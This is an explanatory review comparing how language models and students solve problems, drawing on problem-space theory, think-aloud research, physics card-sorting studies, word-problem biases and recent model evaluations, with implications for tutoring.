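# How language models and students solve problems: similarities, differences and what they mean for tutoring

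## The two kinds of problem solver and how studies compare them

Language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most are then trained to follow instructions, which makes them usable as chatbots, and students now use them for homework, revision and explanations. Researchers in psychology, education and computer science have begun to give models and students the same problems and compare their answers, mistakes, working and effort. Some of the interest is scientific, since any program that solves a problem is a possible explanation of how people solve it. The comparison also matters for tutoring, because a tutor has to understand why a wrong answer looked right to the student. A model that solves problems differently from students may do this poorly.

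Researchers were comparing computer programs with human problem solvers before chatbots existed. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, and looked for similarities between its behaviour and people's. In *Human Problem Solving*, a summary of their theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell wrote that such a program explains human problem solving only to the extent that it uses the same processes. This condition still applies, because a correct proof shows only that the program's method is good enough for the problem, and people may use a different method that is also good enough.

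### How a student solves a problem

In Simon and Newell's account, a problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of permitted moves, called operators, that turn one state into another. A state is what the solver knows at a given moment. The states and operators make up a problem space, and solving the problem means searching that space for a path from start to goal. For example, in the Tower of Hanoi the solver moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Four discs have only 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements, yet adults have to work at the puzzle, and most find the five-disc version, with 243, very difficult. Simon and Newell estimated from recordings of people thinking aloud that a person visits about ten states a minute. At that rate, which states a person chooses to visit matters far more than the size of the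 space.

People choose by rules of thumb, or heuristics. In Simon and Newell's best-known example, the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver is told that D = 5. Nine letters remain for nine digits, so there are 9! = 362,880 possible assignments, and someone who tried five a minute would need about a month. Many people finish within ten minutes because they start with the columns that allow the fewest possibilities. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and carries 1. In the column where O + E gives O, E has to be 0 or 9, and 0 is already used, so E = 9. The second column from the right makes R odd (twice L, plus the carried 1), the leftmost column makes it larger than 5, and 9 is already used, so R = 7. The solver can continue this way until only N, B and O are left. People fill in the digits in roughly this order, which gives evidence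 about their method that the finished sum cannot provide.

When a problem offers no such chain of deductions, people often use means-ends analysis. They look for the largest difference between the present state and the goal, pick an operator that would reduce it, and, if something blocks that operator, make removing the obstacle a new goal. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, quotes a person working through the Tower of Hanoi aloud, who reasons that disc 4 has to go to peg 3, but disc 3 is in the way, so disc 3 has to go to peg 2, where disc 1 is in the way. Each obstacle adds a goal to remember. Anderson reports that the time people take over a move correlates strongly with the number of goals they must set before making it.

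Those goals must share space in working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. Simon and Newell put its capacity at about seven symbols. Later estimates are lower. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan found that people who could not rehearse silently recalled about three chunks, a chunk being a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. Researchers still debate how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* shows, but they agree that it is small.

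Experts get round the limit on working memory by grouping information into chunks. Maries and Singh (2023), in *Helping students become proficient problem solvers Part I*, describe an experiment in which Chase and Simon showed people a chessboard very briefly and asked them to rebuild the position. Chess experts could replace far more pieces than novices when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. A physics instructor may likewise hold a vector's magnitude, direction and components as one item, while a beginner has to hold each separately. A beginner who uses means-ends analysis also has to keep track of the goal and the distance to it. Sweller, whose work Maries and Singh summarise, argued that this search usually produces an answer but leaves the student little capacity to learn from the exercise.

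Limited short-term memory also shapes strategy. Chess players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, then return to the position they started from and follow another. A program that can store every position it has visited can search more efficiently by repeatedly switching to the most promising one. Simon and Newell took the players' habit as further evidence that human short-term memory is small.

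Long-term memory has no known limit, but storing a new item takes several seconds, and skill accumulates slowly. In Anderson's theory, students first solve problems by analogy with an example. Practice then turns the steps into condition–action rules, such as "if the goal is to show that two triangles are congruent, try to show that their corresponding parts are congruent." Time and errors fall with practice according to P = A × N^(−b), where P is the time or the number of errors, N is the number of practice trials, A is a scaling constant and b is a learning rate, usually below one. If b is 0.5, a student needs four times as much practice to halve the time for a step.

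The theory describes how a solver searches a problem space but explains little about where that space comes from, as its founders admitted. Simon and Newell gave the example of arranging a knock-out tennis tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. Searching through all possible draws is hopeless, but someone who notices that every match removes one player sees at once that any draw takes 108 matches. Ohlsson (2012) still regards heuristic search as the core of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but calls it "seriously incomplete" because the origin of problem spaces and search strategies remains unexplained. Finding the right representation may be most of the work for a student facing a word problem.

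### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, so that the probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. When T is near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token. Raising T makes it pick less likely tokens more often. Because of this random choice, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

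The scores depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, software compares the model's prediction at each point in the text with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Since the text includes many worked solutions, a worked solution becomes a probable continuation of a problem. *Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of programs for mathematical word problems, contrasts language models with earlier neural-network solvers, which typically output only a formula. If a problem asks how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour, an older solver would produce 12 / 60 × 50, whereas a language model would write a sentence or two that works out the pay per minute and multiplies it by 50 to get $10.

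Reasoning models usually go through a further stage of training on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model generates many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable, so nobody has to supply worked solutions. The trained model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, often trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, observe that this training rewards outcomes without examining the processes that produce them.

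A model uses its trace in some of the ways a student uses scrap paper. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so later steps can use intermediate results the model has already written, and it can draw on thousands of tokens of its own working at once. Solving a problem does not change the model's parameters, so while a student is a slightly different solver after ten exercises, a model is not, unless the earlier exercises are still in the text it is working from or its developer trains it again.

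### Designs for comparing the two

For most coursework, comparing scores is no longer informative. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced in July 2026 that their systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as the news agency AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Ordinary university material is much easier. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) describe giving three models a physics test that had never been online, in the winter of 2025–26. The best model averaged 97%, against 62% for first-year students. When a solver gets nearly everything right, its score reveals little, so researchers have to look at the items it misses, at its working, or at what happens when they alter the problem.

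| Design | What researchers do | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test | Give both solvers identical questions and count correct answers | How often each succeeds, overall and item by item | How either reached its answers |
| Matched wrong answers | Compare the wrong options or wrong numbers that each gives | Whether mistakes coincide more often than chance predicts | Whether a shared mistake has a shared cause |
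| Compared traces | Label the steps in transcripts of people thinking aloud and in models' written working | Which kinds of step appear, how often and in what order | Steps that neither solver put into words |
| Time against tokens | Set people's solving times beside the length of models' traces | Whether the same problems take more out of both | Whether a second and a token measure the same kind of effort |
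| Reworded problems | Change names, numbers or irrelevant details and keep the method of solution | How far success depends on a familiar form | Whether students would falter too, unless they also get both versions |
| Model playing a student | Instruct or train a model to answer as a learner of a given level | How closely its answers match those of real learners | How the model itself solves problems, or why the learners err |

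Wrong answers carry more information than right ones, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. A study that counts how often two solvers give the same wrong answer still needs to compare that count with the agreement expected by chance. On a four-option question, two solvers who both miss and pick blindly among the three distractors will agree one time in three. They will agree more often if hurried readers tend to pick the same distractor, but that agreement reflects the question more than a shared misconception. A study that finds both the same wrong option and the same faulty step in the working has much stronger evidence of a shared misconception than one that finds either alone.

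Students' time and models' tokens are harder to compare, since researchers dispute whether the length of a trace tracks effort at all. The last design in the table differs from the others because it tests how well a model imitates students. A model can imitate a weak student's answers quite well and still solve the same problems perfectly when not asked to imitate anyone, so a good match is evidence of how well it imitates the student, not of how it solves problems itself.

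### What can spoil a comparison

Most established tests have been on the internet for years, often with their answer keys, and a model may have been trained on them. If so, its score reflects both competence in the subject and familiarity with the questions, and it is unclear how much of each. Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem by using a test that was still unpublished when they collected their data. They acknowledge that the physics was standard textbook material, so the models had presumably been trained on many similar problems. The students had also seen similar problems, though far fewer.

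Tufino and colleagues put each question to each model 30 times and compared the results with those of 267 students. These sample sizes can mislead, because 30 runs of one model are like one student answering the same question 30 times and forgetting it in between. The runs vary because tokens are drawn at random, whereas students vary because they know different things. Running a model 3,000 times would measure its success rate more precisely but add no information about models in general. Tufino and colleagues also warn that the standard deviations have different meanings, since a model's describes the spread across questions and the students' describes the spread across people.

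A wrong answer may also have nothing to do with the subject of the test. On one question about a drone crossing a river, GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, misread the diagram in all 30 runs and then applied correct physics to its misreading. It scored zero, and letting it reason for longer barely helped. Anyone who saw only the score would conclude that the model, unlike most of the students, did not understand relative velocity.

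Wording also lowered a model's score elsewhere in the test. The English version of one question translated an Italian phrase as "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity theory, and GPT-5.2 answered wrongly in 97% of runs, although 87% of students got the question right. Replacing the word with "attached" raised the model's accuracy to 80%. Unlike an ordinary exam, the prompt told each model to describe the picture, then derive the physics, then choose a letter. The models' settings also differed, as Google's two models ran with reasoning mode on, while OpenAI's model ran with it off for a technical reason and averaged 73%. With reasoning mode on, OpenAI's model scored 85 or 86%, a gain larger than the difference many studies find between models.

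The people in a comparison need as much scrutiny as the models. Li and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and wrote problems that require no specialist knowledge. This is a sensible way to study how people reason in general, but it is weaker evidence about students, who work on material they have only half learned, usually after recent teaching and with a grade at stake. A sample of first-year physics students at a single Italian university is better evidence about students, but it covers only one population with one curriculum.

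Finally, the model a study tested may become unavailable. Google released the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and withdrew it on 9 March 2026, so Tufino and colleagues had to run a later check on its successor. They plan to publish the raw outputs, which will let others re-examine how the answers were coded but not ask the old model new questions.

### Speech and written working as evidence

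With two of the designs, compared traces and (less directly) matched wrong answers, researchers may be tempted to read a solver's words as an account of its thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave the classic analysis of that step for people in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They proposed that people who think aloud can voice only what passes through short-term memory, which later writers mostly call working memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 can report the intermediate results they hold there, such as 315 for 7 × 45, while someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly and has no intermediate result to report.

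In this account, verbal reports are incomplete for three reasons: some information never enters short-term memory, some enters it but goes unspoken, and some is forgotten by the time the researcher asks. People tend to fall silent when the mental load is heaviest, which is when a researcher would most like to hear them. Practice keeps more information out of short-term memory, because well-rehearsed steps run faster and leave only their result there. In an experiment by Rees and Israel that Ericsson and Simon cite, people solved a long series of anagrams that all used the same rearrangement of letters. They chose the solution that fitted the pattern even when another was possible, but did not report noticing any pattern. An expert's transcript can therefore be shorter than a novice's because the expert knows more. Li and colleagues recognise that the same effect may cause their own comparison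 with models to understate human reasoning.

The way a researcher asks students to share their thinking can also change that thinking. Ericsson and Simon concluded that just voicing one's thoughts may slow a person down a little but does not change the course of the thinking, though they described the evidence for this as relatively modest. Asking for explanations can change it. In one study, teenagers who had to say aloud how figures were alike or different did better on a reasoning test than those who said it silently to themselves, but took longer. A teacher who asks a student to justify each step is therefore to some extent teaching, and the transcript shows how the student thinks with that help.

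A person's speech accompanies their thinking, whereas a model's written trace is part of its computation, since later tokens depend on earlier ones. But the trace shows only the token chosen at each step, not the long calculation that produced it, and training that rewards correct final answers does not require the working to describe that calculation accurately. A model can also give a correct answer with faulty working. In one case that Tufino and colleagues give, about water in a container sliding down a rough slope, GPT-5.2 argued that the water's surface would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible, and still picked the right option. They therefore treat the written reasoning as observable behaviour and make no claim about the process behind it.

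Both kinds of record are more useful when a researcher can check them against other evidence. For people, this may be eye movements, the time taken over each step, or the order in which someone fills in the digits of DONALD. With a model, the researcher can check more directly by changing a line of the working, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether the answer changes.

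## How knowledge is organised and applied to new problems

A student can know that energy is conserved and still not notice that a problem calls for it. Maries and Singh list this failure separately from lacking the knowledge and from retrieving it but applying it wrongly. Gerace and Beatty (2005), in *Teaching vs. Learning*, attribute this failure to the way students store what they know. They write that experts organise their knowledge under a few fundamental principles, while beginners organise it in the order they learned it. Researchers study how people organise problems by asking them to sort a set of problems into groups.

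### Sorting physics problems

The best-known sorting experiment comes from *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). The experts were eight advanced PhD students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil or paper, each person sorted 24 textbook problems, typed on cards, into groups based on how they would solve them.

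Novices and experts both made between eight and nine piles on average, and each group's piles changed little when they sorted the cards again. But the two groups put different problems together. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts grouped one of those inclined-plane problems with a problem about a spring, because both can be solved using conservation of energy. Chi and colleagues used "surface structure" to mean the objects, physics terms and arrangements mentioned in a problem, and "deep structure" to mean the physical law that solves it.

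The experts took about 45 seconds a problem on the first sort and the novices about 30, probably because finding the principle takes extra work. When eight novices and eight experts (graduate students) circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. But the experts inferred more from those words. For instance, they spoke of a "before and after situation", which no problem mentioned.

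### Two pairs of problems

Chi and colleagues also wrote 20 problems in which the same objects appear with different principles. In one pair, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block. One version asks for the tension in the rope, and the other for the speed at which he lands. Suppose the man has a mass of 80 kg and the block 60 kg, and he descends 5 m from rest. To find the tension T, a solver applies Newton's second law to each body, with a as their shared acceleration:

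80 × 9.8 − T = 80a and T − 60 × 9.8 = 60a

Adding the equations gives a = 1.4 m/s², and so T = 672 N. Conservation of energy is a quicker way to find the landing speed. The man loses more potential energy than the block gains, and the difference, 20 × 9.8 × 5 = 980 J, becomes the kinetic energy of both, ½ × 140 × v². This gives v ≈ 3.7 m/s without needing the tension. One novice put both versions in a pile described as "always a block of some mass hanging down".

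In another problem, a block falls onto a spring, and the solver has to find how far the spring compresses. The problem looks nothing like the one about the man on the rope, but it can also be solved by comparing the energy at two moments. If a 2 kg block falls 0.4 m before it touches a spring of stiffness 1,960 N/m, the compression d satisfies 2 × 9.8 × (0.4 + d) = ½ × 1,960 × d², so d = 0.1 m. An expert who read this problem aloud suggested conservation of energy as soon as she got to the height of the drop. A novice chose equations by the objects in the problem, recalling F = Mg for gravity and F = −kx for springs, and set the two forces equal. Both equations are correct, but with these numbers the novice's method gives 0.01 m from any height, which is how far the spring would compress if the block were resting on it.

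The principles are less distinct than the sorting task suggests, because some problems can be solved with more than one. The man's landing speed, for example, can also be calculated from the acceleration, since v² = 2 × 1.4 × 5. Chi and colleagues assigned each such problem to the principle that gave the simplest solution, but many of the physics faculty whom Mason and Singh consulted for *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2011) thought that any correct method should count as expert.

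### Replications

Later studies with more people gave less clear-cut results. Mason and Singh had 403 students in three introductory courses, 21 graduate students and 7 faculty members sort 25 problems, and counted how many each person placed in a "good" category, meaning one named for the right principle. On average, students in the calculus-based course placed 34.4% of the problems in good categories, and those in an algebra-based course placed 18.7%. The calculus students' scores overlapped heavily with those of the graduate students, who did much worse than the faculty. This weakens the original contrast, in which graduate students were the experts.

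Only seven of the original 24 problems survive. None of the eight original novices made a pile for Newton's second law, but 18% of the 109 students who sorted the surviving seven did. Half of the original novices made a pile for inclined planes, compared with 19% of these students. Mason and Singh suggest that the original volunteers may have forgotten some of the course, while their own students were still taking it.

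The choice of problems matters as well. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, describe a replication by Veldhuis with 94 introductory students and 20 professors. Neither problems modelled on the original set nor ordinary textbook problems gave a clear result. The professors sorted by principle, and the students in a more mixed way, only when the set was designed so that each problem combined one object with one principle. In their own experiment, they asked 18 professors and 23 novices to sort 50 problems. Most of the variation came from a trait unrelated to expertise, which they called "stacker" versus "spreader", roughly whether a person prefers a few large piles or many small ones. Based on an informal survey of colleagues, they also report that attempts to repeat the 1981 result fail more often than not and that the failures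 go unpublished.

Surface features can mislead experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked people whether two problems would be solved in the same way. Experts relied mostly on deep structure, but a surface resemblance still made their judgements worse. Together, the replications support a gradual shift towards principles as people gain experience, with wide variation at every stage, rather than a sharp divide between novices and experts.

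### Sorting by models

Researchers have rarely given a model the same task. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) uploaded 60 multiple-choice questions from two of his old final exams to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and asked it to categorise them by similarity of solution. The model returned 18 categories, including "Forces & Newton's laws", "Circuits" and "Fluids & buoyancy". Kortemeyer judged the result "not novice-like".

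That description is fair, but the test was easy. The questions covered a whole year of physics, so sorting them by textbook chapter would produce much the same piles, and a label such as "Circuits" names a kind of object as much as a principle. Kortemeyer ran the sort once and had no students or professors sort the same questions. A harder test would use problems like the man on the rope, where sorting by object would give different piles from sorting by principle.

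Passing that test would not show that a model's knowledge is organised like an expert's. People's labels can mislead too. The novice with the pile of hanging blocks also had a pile called "Conservation of Energy", which held two problems that mention energy but require conservation of momentum. When Chi and colleagues asked this student to say everything they could about inclined planes, the student mentioned conservation of energy as something a problem might involve. Two experts mentioned it as something to do, and one added the condition that the plane is smooth. Wolf and colleagues similarly criticise the original analysis for comparing the names and sizes of piles without checking which problems were in them.

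The risk is greater with a model, because its training text contains an enormous number of problems printed beside the names of the principles that solve them. A student who can name the right principle for an unfamiliar problem has usually had to learn something about using it, but a model could have learned the names without learning how to use the principles. Kortemeyer gives a similar caution in another part of the same study, where GPT-5 Thinking filled in a survey of attitudes to physics five times and gave the expert's answer to every item. He writes that the survey was validated on people, and that with a model it probes learned patterns of response rather than beliefs.

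### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got 40% of the tasks wrong when producing an example, 40% when editing one, and about 27.5% when judging whether a given example was genuine, a task on which guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. (The paper reports this last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.) In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then stated that they did not rhyme.

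Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept. The same argument would apply to a card-sorting task designed for students.

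Its weak point is the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it, since teachers know many who cannot. Gerace (1992), in *Contributions from Cognitive Research to Mathematics and Science Education*, describes students who learn to identify a power as the small number at the upper right of the x, and then lose the idea when they see sin²x. Such students can repeat the concept and appear to understand it, but only in the setting where they learned it. The rhyming example is still odd by human standards, because few people who can explain a rhyme scheme and spot a failed rhyme would write a failed rhyme without noticing. The overall error rates are harder to interpret without people's scores on the same tasks.

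These results also describe models from early 2025 or before. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them, had the lowest error rate at judging examples but tied for the highest at editing them, so reasoning at length did not reliably help. Current models are much stronger, and at least in physics they can apply what they know. The best model in Tufino and colleagues' test got nearly every question right. It is less clear whether the gap between knowing and applying has closed as far in poetry or psychology.

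### When the wording changes

If a solver organises methods by their underlying principles, changing a problem's story should make little difference to performance. Early evidence on models was mixed. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Kortemeyer altered the surface details of an item from the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used test of basic mechanics, and that ChatGPT still answered correctly. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) tried to separate the effects of a problem's core content, such as its numbers and operations, from those of its phrasing, and concluded that models rely on the content more than researchers had assumed. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reviewed other experiments and reached the opposite view, that models learn superficial rules of thumb from their training data and miss the underlying structure.

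A stricter test is to add an irrelevant detail, as one of Kortemeyer's problems does. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an elevator while the cable pulls upwards with a force of 9,410 N. The elevator and scale together have a mass of 815 kg. Students have to find the scale reading, first on Earth and then on the Moon with the same cable force. Many start a new calculation for the Moon. If m is her mass and M is the total mass, the acceleration is a = 9,410/M − g, so the scale reads m(g + a) = 9,410 × m/M. Gravity cancels, and the reading is 645 N in both places. A third part replaces her with a toddler of one-fifth her mass, which tempts students to divide the answer by five and get 129 N. The correct answer is 137 N, because M has changed too. GPT-5 Thinking avoided both traps, and its symbolic solution included the fact that g cancels. This is only modest evidence, because the problem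 is a decade old and of a standard type.

Wording still affects recent models in other cases. GPT-5.2, for example, had trouble with the word "comoving" on a question most students got right. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that rephrasing mathematics questions that had complicated sentence structures raised accuracy across several models and sets of problems. Rephrasing adds no mathematics, so the models must already have been able to do some of the problems they had missed. Gerace and Beatty describe the same thing in students, who often have the knowledge a problem needs but do not think of it without a prompt.

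*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) presented the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats and found roughly a tenfold difference in accuracy between the best and the worst. In one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers attributed 96.8% of the variation in the last layer's activity to the format and only 3.2% to the logic. They take these results as evidence that the model has no single, format-independent representation of a logic circuit. The accuracy gap is better evidence for this than the percentage, because the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token and would depend heavily on format anyway.

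People also have trouble when a problem is reworded. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites decades of research in which people struggled to separate an argument's logic from its content, and in which those who solved one version of a problem could not always solve another with the same structure. Relying on surface features is often sensible. Chi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which college students could often classify an algebra problem from its first phrase. A student who heard "a river steamer" might expect a question about travelling upstream and downstream, and would usually be right. A drop in accuracy after rewording therefore does not show that a solver has learned only surface patterns.

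### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look inside a model for groupings that its answers do not reveal. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight small open models solve 3,800 mathematics problems. They recorded how strongly each part of a model's network responded while the model processed its own working, then had a program group the solutions by these records without using any labels. When the program grouped the solutions by their text, 82% of the groups consisted mainly of one topic, such as algebra. When it used the internal records, 37% did, and on competition problems only 1 group in 86 did.

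Two larger language models then judged whether the solutions at the centre of each group shared a specific method. Their answer was yes for 82% and 77% of the groups, compared with 6% and 11% of comparison sets drawn from other groups. Asking for a different method produced a solution in a different group for 60 to 96% of problems, depending on the model, while rewording the problem usually left the solution in the same group.

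This measures something different from an expert's way of sorting, although the results look similar. The physicists in 1981 had to recognise the method before solving anything, whereas these records come from models already carrying out a solution. Two solutions that use the same steps would probably produce similar activity even in a model that chose its method by the objects in the problem. Internal groups can also differ from topics for reasons unrelated to method. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) likewise found that a model's internal groupings barely matched mathematical topics, and that they also differed in problem format, solution length and difficulty.

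*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, comes closer to testing whether knowledge carries over to new problems. The researchers paired each of two topics, probability and combinatorics, with each of two methods: finding a quantity that stays the same throughout a process, and counting the same collection in two ways. They trained five small models on 450 worked solutions from one combination and tested them on the others.

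Language models improved more when they trained on problems that shared the test problems' method but not their topic than when they trained on the same topic with a different method. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, even though problems on the same topic were closer in wording. In a second experiment with new topics and methods, the advantage was 14.3 points, and it appeared for every model and every combination of topic and method. For instance, on combinatorics problems that use unchanging quantities, Meta's Llama-3-8B went from 0.8% correct to 25.7% after practising that method on probability problems, but only to 6.4% after practising combinatorics with the other method. Practising the same topic with a different method lowered the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B in both experiments.

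## Word problems and arithmetic, step by step

The transfer experiments reported how many answers were correct, but such counts do not show where a failed solution went wrong. Arithmetic word problems are simple enough that we can find the mistake. Suppose Anna has 8 marbles, which is 5 fewer than Ben has. How many does Ben have? The answer is 13, but a child may well subtract 5 from 8 and answer 3.

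Researchers often divide solving a word problem into three stages. Suppose Anna has 8 marbles, 5 fewer than Ben, and the question is how many Ben has. The solver first works out from the text that Ben has more marbles than Anna, then plans an operation (8 + 5), then calculates. A child who answers 3 has calculated 8 − 5 correctly, but decided to subtract after seeing two numbers and the word "fewer". Checking the answer against the story would reveal the mistake, because Ben would have fewer marbles than Anna.

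### Misleading comparisons

Psychologists call the wording of the marble problem inconsistent because its keyword suggests the wrong operation. "Ben has 5 more marbles than Anna" states the same fact consistently, and children find it easier. In 1987 Lewis and Mayer proposed that people have to turn an inconsistent sentence round before they can use it, and that they make errors in this extra step. Some students skip the first stage and turn the numbers and keywords straight into an equation without picturing the situation. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) describe this shortcut, known as direct translation, in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*.

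Comparisons are hard for children even when the wording helps. If Anna has 8 marbles and Ben gives her 5, the sum is again 8 + 5, but a child can act out the story by counting on from 8. In a comparison, the child has no exchange to act out and has to match one collection against the other, which seems to take a more sophisticated strategy.

Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, tested whether models find the same problems hard. They generated new problems, so that the models were unlikely to have met them in training. A program chose a sequence of relationships between people and their possessions, filled in names, objects and numbers, and put the result into sentence templates. GPT-3.5 Turbo then corrected the grammar. The problems came in pairs that differed in one feature, with 500 pairs for each of three tests:

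- For understanding, one problem had a consistent comparison and the other an inconsistent one.
- For planning, one problem described a transfer and the other a comparison, with the same arithmetic.
- For calculation, one problem needed a carry and the other did not, as with 348 + 228 and 345 + 231, which both make 576.

The researchers tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral, each before and after training to follow instructions, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Most models answered once immediately and once after a prompt to think step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models when they wrote out their steps.

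| Model | Consistent / inconsistent | Transfer / comparison | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67.0 / 28.6 | 79.4 / 48.0 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.8 / 33.6 | 83.4 / 52.0 | 78.6 / 75.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 85.4 / 71.6 | 98.2 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 94.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2 / 87.8 | 97.0 / 93.0 | 97.8 / 98.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4 / 72.4 | 99.2 / 91.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 |

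Every model did worse on problems with inconsistent wording, and the difference was statistically significant in 20 of 23 tests. Transfer problems were easier than comparison problems in all but one case. The exception was the version of Mistral 7B without instruction training, which did 9 points better on comparison problems. Carrying made a significant difference in only one of 23 tests.

Writing out the steps usually widened the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent problems. Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that starts at 14% correct has little room for a gap. But the version of Llama 2 13B without instruction training improved from 17.2% to 30.2% on consistent problems and fell from 14.0% to 8.6% on inconsistent ones, so writing out the steps seems to have caused more errors on the inconsistent ones.

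The evidence on carrying is weaker than the count suggests. GPT-4 Turbo was right 99.6% of the time with or without a carry, which leaves no room for an effect. The four smaller Llama 2 models scored 5 to 7 points lower on sums with a carry when they answered immediately, but few if any of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral 7B is more informative because it scored about 72% on both kinds of sum.

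Opedal and colleagues think the training text is the most plausible cause of the two child-like effects. In three public collections of word problems that the models had probably trained on, they found about 260 transfer problems and only 18 comparisons, 15 of them consistent and 3 inconsistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo also sometimes rewrote an inconsistent comparison as a consistent one when correcting grammar, which hints at a bias toward the consistent form. If this explanation is right, models have trouble with the marble problem because such sentences are rare in their training text, whereas children have trouble because turning the sentence round is difficult.

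The results would also fit if models and children understood the text in the same way, but the study cannot establish that they do. It compared models with published findings about children, so only the direction of each effect is comparable. It also scored answers only as right or wrong, so a model's wrong answer was not necessarily 3 when the correct answer was 13.

### Newer models and problems that make no sense

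Those earlier models are now long out of date. Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems, five times each, to five OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5. On the 213 standard problems, which need only a straightforward use of the numbers given, the models scored between 86% and 100%, and o3 got every problem right on every attempt. Twenty of the problems came from PISA, an international test, and 15-year-olds had averaged 41% on them. The researchers did not vary the wording of comparisons, but with scores this high, such wording is unlikely to have a large effect on standard problems.

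Researchers have also used problems that can't be solved by translating the words directly into arithmetic. If Steve buys four planks of 2.5 m each, how many 1 m planks can he cut from them? Multiplying gives 10, but each plank yields only two, so the answer is 8. If he were pouring four 2.5-litre containers of water into 1-litre bottles, 10 would be right. In an older problem, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and students are asked for the captain's age. In the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders gave a number, such as 36. The children may have known that this was absurd and still thought that a mathematics lesson required an answer.

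On a set of classic problems of this kind, acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% for GPT-5. The models did quite well on problems that required realistic assumptions to reach an answer. For example, o3 assumed that hardly anyone buys Christmas cards in the three months after December. They did worse when they could get an answer just by calculating with the given numbers. In one problem, a harvest season lasted 1,181 weeks, and o3 multiplied this by weekly savings of $275 without comment. It treated 29% of the senseless problems as if they made sense.

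Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models have perfected solving word problems without making sense of them, which students are also good at. The errors are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not show that models cannot represent a situation. The prompt presented each task as a mathematical word problem, which creates the same expectation as a classroom does, and the answer about Christmas cards depends on knowing how people behave. The researchers expect that different training or prompting would improve the results.

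Extra text can still mislead models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that inserting misleading passages into a graduate economics exam lowered accuracy as much for reasoning models as for others. The reasoning models' answers varied more from run to run, whereas models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

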